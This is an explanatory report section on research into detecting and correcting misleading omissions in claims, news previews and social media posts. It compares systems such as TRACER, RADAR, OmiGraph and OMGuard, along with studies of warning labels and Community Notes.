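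## Tests of ways to detect and correct misleading omissions

A record of normal maintenance traffic would help those analysts by showing that the notice couldn't explain the whole slowdown. Researchers have built programs meant to find missing facts like this, mostly for political claims and news. Social media platforms have also tried adding context to posts, which gives some evidence of how readers respond to it.

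### Why checking each sentence isn't enough

A typical fact-checking program splits a text into separate claims, looks for evidence about each one and marks it true or false. All three sentences in the lender's letter would pass, because the applicant infers the false message from the three together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that splitting up a text can preserve the truth of each statement but lose what the text suggests without stating. One system it covers, VeriFin, checks financial claims and accepted none of 600 incorrect ones in a test, but it would find nothing to reject in a company's statement that misled readers using only correct figures.

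Adding context to each claim before checking it doesn't necessarily help. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if including it would change the verdict on the claim. The lender's letter would pass this test too, because "We require an income of at least 30,000" is still true after someone mentions the postcode rule, even though the reader can no longer conclude that 30,000 would be enough.

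A checker therefore needs the missing fact, the inference that the fact would change, and a source for the fact. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, describe a program called TRACER that looks for these. In their example, a politician says that unemployment is at its lowest for 50 years and that this shows the government's policies are working. The unemployment figure is correct. TRACER works in four steps:

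1. It separates evidence that the claim already includes from evidence that it leaves out, such as the fact that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work.
2. It infers the conclusion that the claim encourages, here that the economy is doing well.
3. It lists the assumptions behind that conclusion and asks whether the conclusion would survive if each one were false.
4. It looks for omitted evidence about the assumptions that matter, then reconsiders the verdict.

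Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on 2,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated. Adding TRACER to an existing checker raised the number of half-truths it found from about 154 to 271, out of 406, but also raised the number of claims it wrongly flagged as half-truths from about 133 to 219. The checker's F1 score for half-truths, which combines the share of half-truths found with the share of flagged claims that are half-truths, rose from 44.4 to 60.5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

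Not all of these half-truths were curated explanations. PolitiFact's "Half True" rating, as *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) quotes it, covers statements that are only "partially accurate" as well as those that leave out important details. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of an advert claiming that Florida's governor cut education to pay for corporate tax breaks. PolitiFact rated it half true, partly because the link it claimed between the cuts and the tax breaks was unclear. TRACER's test also counted "Mostly False" claims as false, although that rating includes claims that ignore critical facts.

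TRACER also had an unusual advantage because its evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, where a journalist had already found the missing facts. In *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested RADAR, a system that has to search nearly 42,000 documents for evidence. One language model plays a politician defending the claim, another plays a scientist looking for missing context, and a third judges the debate.

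| | All the evidence supplied | Evidence found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for half-truths, one model working alone | 51.1 | 41.5 |
| F1 for half-truths, RADAR's debate | 61.1 | 56.5 |
| Overall accuracy, RADAR's debate | 83.6% | 77.7% |

The debate helped considerably, but the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that called every claim false would have matched PolitiFact's ratings about 75 per cent of the time. On a second dataset, RADAR's F1 score was only 23.8 for a category that combined cherry-picked and conflicting evidence.

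### Comparing a post with other coverage

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OmiGraph, a system that searches other news about an event for facts that a post left out. It gathers similar articles from the days before the post appeared, and a language model suggests what the post omitted and why. A second program combines these suggestions with the post's wording to classify the post as real news or misinformation.

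Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, have a language model write out each missing fact as a short phrase. In their example, a post describes a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. It omits two facts found in other reports, that only two officers were on duty and that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings.

Both systems used the same collections of English posts, from Twitter and fact-checking sites, and Chinese posts from the social network Weibo. The scores below average the F1 scores for real news and misinformation:

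| System | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a standard language model, on the post alone | 71.1 | 78.5 |
| BERT with OmiGraph | 75.3 | 84.1 |
| OmiGraph with its best partner system | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| *Latent Causal Void* | 78.6 | 88.7 |

The English margin between the last two rows is doubtful. *Latent Causal Void* reports 80.8 per cent accuracy in English, but F1 scores of 79.3 for real news and 78.0 for misinformation. Accuracy must lie between those two scores, so at least one of the figures is wrong. OmiGraph's 76.1 has a similar problem, because it is higher than both of the scores it is supposed to average. The Chinese results don't have these errors.

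It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from finding real omissions. When Wang and colleagues had a language model generate the missing context instead of retrieving news coverage, BERT's English score rose to between 73.4 and 74.2. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on actual coverage. In *Latent Causal Void*, removing the written descriptions of the missing facts but keeping the links to other articles lowered the English score by 3 points, which is better evidence that the content of the omission matters.

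The labels in these datasets record whether a post was real or fake, not whether it left out something important. Wang and colleagues' main example is a post claiming that Chicago had an official policy of protecting criminals who prey on residents, and a checker would object to the claim itself rather than to an omission. The posts are also short, averaging about 1.4 sentences in the English data, so nearly all of them must leave out most of the story.

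### Comparing a headline with its article

News previews on social media are a cleaner test, because the full article supplies the missing context. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 previews for *What's Left Unsaid?*, each with a headline and a photograph. One headline described members of the Turkish military standing guard in an Istanbul square. A reader might assume they were keeping order, but the article was about a failed military coup.

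To label each preview, an AI model described what a reader would understand from it, then what the same reader would understand from the article. It marked the preview as misleading if the article overturned the first impression rather than just adding detail. A second model repeated the process, and the researchers kept only the previews on which the two models agreed. Three people then checked the 1,000 previews in the test set and agreed with 94 per cent of the labels.

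Li and colleagues used the rest of the previews to train a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Their system, OMGuard, matched the accuracy of a model with 235 billion parameters, but the two made different mistakes. These numbers follow from the published rates:

| | OMGuard | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading previews found, of 500 | 440 | 380 |
| Other previews wrongly flagged, of 500 | 80 | 20 |
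| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |

Half of the test previews were misleading, which is probably far more than in an ordinary news feed. If 100 of every 1,000 previews were misleading, OMGuard would detect 88 of them but wrongly flag 144 others. The larger model would detect 76 and wrongly flag 36, so a platform might well prefer it. The comparison also favours OMGuard because only OMGuard was trained on 5,000 examples labelled by the same method as the test.

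OMGuard can also rewrite a misleading headline, adding no more than three words. It corrected 75 per cent of a set of 265 headlines, while the larger model corrected about half. These were relatively easy cases, because the researchers had excluded headlines that another AI model couldn't fix. When a model was told only that a headline was misleading, not which fact was missing, it succeeded 17 per cent of the time. AI models judged whether the rewrites worked, although three people checked a sample of 100 reference corrections and accepted 95 per cent. Nobody compared what separate groups of readers believed after seeing the old or new headlines.

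### Recognising a misreading without the evidence

Current models are good at guessing what a misleading message will make people think. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, gave five models 2,216 messages that fact-checkers had examined. The models also saw basic details such as the speaker, date and setting, but not the fact-checkers' evidence. One message accurately reported changes in American poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden, but included too little about the pandemic and temporary relief programmes. It encouraged readers to credit Trump's policies for a fall in poverty and blame Biden's for a rise.

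Between 84 and 97 per cent of the predicted interpretations fully matched the reference answer, depending on the model. The models were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, such as by omission, exaggeration or false attribution. Claude Fable 5 did best, with an average F1 score of 52.0 across the categories and 46.3 for omission. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.6 for omission.

This gap makes sense because the poverty message's intended conclusion is obvious, but a model has to know about the relief programmes to see what is missing. The high scores for interpretation don't show that models can tell when a conclusion is wrong. Only 63 of the 2,216 messages were labelled as not misleading, and the best F1 score for recognising them was 39.3.

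GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the reference answers from fact-checking articles, and people then checked them. The "likely reader interpretation" is therefore an informed guess about readers, as are OMGuard's labels. The other detectors learned from verdicts on the claims themselves. None of them was tested against what ordinary readers believed.

### How readers respond to added context

False alarms matter because people may believe them. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from a system in which AI models debate whether a claim is misinformation. The explanations persuaded people about as well as those of human experts when the system was right, but when it was wrong they could reinforce people's misconceptions, even if people also saw an accurate explanation from a human. The study dealt with misinformation in general, not omissions.

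Facebook has used a "Missing context" label for posts that imply something false without stating it, so the label would suit explanations that mislead through a selection of true facts. The best-known experiments on labels tested more direct warnings about false stories. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that people considered sharing 29.8 per cent of false headlines when none had a label. When some were labelled, the figure fell to 16.1 per cent for those headlines but rose to 36.2 per cent for the unlabelled false ones. People seem to have assumed that someone had checked the unlabelled headlines. If "Missing context" labels have the same effect, a detector that misses a third of half-truths could make that third more convincing.

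In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading articles made people less likely to believe true headlines as well as false ones. A note that supplies a specific fact should be less likely to reduce trust in accurate news, because it gives readers a reason to doubt only one message.

On the social network X, users can write Community Notes on posts they think are misleading. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. In a survey experiment with 1,810 Americans, Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted notes with context more than simple warnings that a post was misleading. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that once a note appeared, a post received 46 per cent fewer reposts and 44 per cent fewer likes than it would have otherwise.

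The delay removes much of the benefit, since a note often takes many hours to appear and most posts spread fastest at the start. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts, 750 before the note appears. Cutting the remaining 250 by 46 per cent prevents 115 reposts, or less than 12 per cent of the total. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that introducing the system had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and suggested that notes came too late. An attacker who only wants to delay a response could therefore succeed even if every note is accurate and persuasive.

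Many notes correct false statements, so these results don't show how well notes work against true but selective ones. Reposts and likes also don't measure belief, since someone might stop sharing a post to avoid embarrassment and still believe it.

### Who decides what is relevant?

The main objection to all these detectors is that every text leaves something out. OmiGraph's analysis found omissions in real news as well as in misinformation, with real news more likely to simplify complex issues. A program that flagged every missing fact would flag every text, so it has to make an editorial judgement about which missing facts are relevant. In politics, people will dispute that judgement. For example, a minister could accept that many new jobs were part-time and still argue that the government's policies were working.

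TRACER counts a missing fact only if it would undermine the conclusion. In the unemployment example, it counts the growth of part-time work but not the fact that hotels and shops did much of the hiring. This filter raised TRACER's average F1 score across true, half-true and false claims from 61.7 to 65.7 by reducing false alarms, though the F1 score for half-truths fell from 61.2 to 60.5.

The program must still determine what the conclusion is. The people checking OMGuard's labels disagreed about the Turkish headline because some took the photograph to show a major military operation, so the article didn't change their impression. The 94 per cent overall agreement makes such disputes look rarer than they are, because the researchers had already discarded the previews on which the two AI models disagreed.

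Community Notes leaves the judgement to people with different views. This makes it harder for one side to impose its idea of relevance, but a useful note may never appear if the two sides can't agree on it.

The objection is weaker for explanations of individual decisions. The applicant wants to know what would get them the loan, and the lender's rule determines whether postcodes are relevant to that. Nobody has to judge whether the lender's policies are good. Relevance is harder to determine with a complex model, because a single decision may have many true explanations.

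### What each remedy requires

Misleading omissions are easiest to detect with the full record, but the attacker often controls it. Readers can check a news preview against the article it links to, but a lender keeps its postcode rule secret. The support-checking monitor described earlier works without the record, but it can't identify the missing fact.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
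|---|---|---|
| Check against the full record | Independent access to what the attacker left out | The attacker may withhold it |
| Rival explainer | An opponent with the missing fact and a reason to reveal it | Two rivals with the same selected evidence may both miss the fact |
| Reader who asks questions | Time, some suspicion and someone obliged to answer | The answer may be another palter |

RADAR's scientist is only a limited rival to the politician because both see the same documents. The scientist can point out a fact that the politician ignored, but not one that the search missed. The competing persuaders in economic theory do better because each can bring new evidence. A loan applicant rarely has someone to bring such evidence, although a consumer group that collected many refusal letters might notice the pattern of postcodes.

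Asking questions requires the fewest tools. It seemed to help the law students who could freely explore the bail model, but not the landowners whose buyer replied with a true but misleading statement. A narrower question might have worked better. If the applicant asks, "Was income the only reason you refused me?", the lender can say no, decline to answer or lie. Declining would itself be a warning, and an ordinary fact-checker with access to the lender's records could catch a lie.
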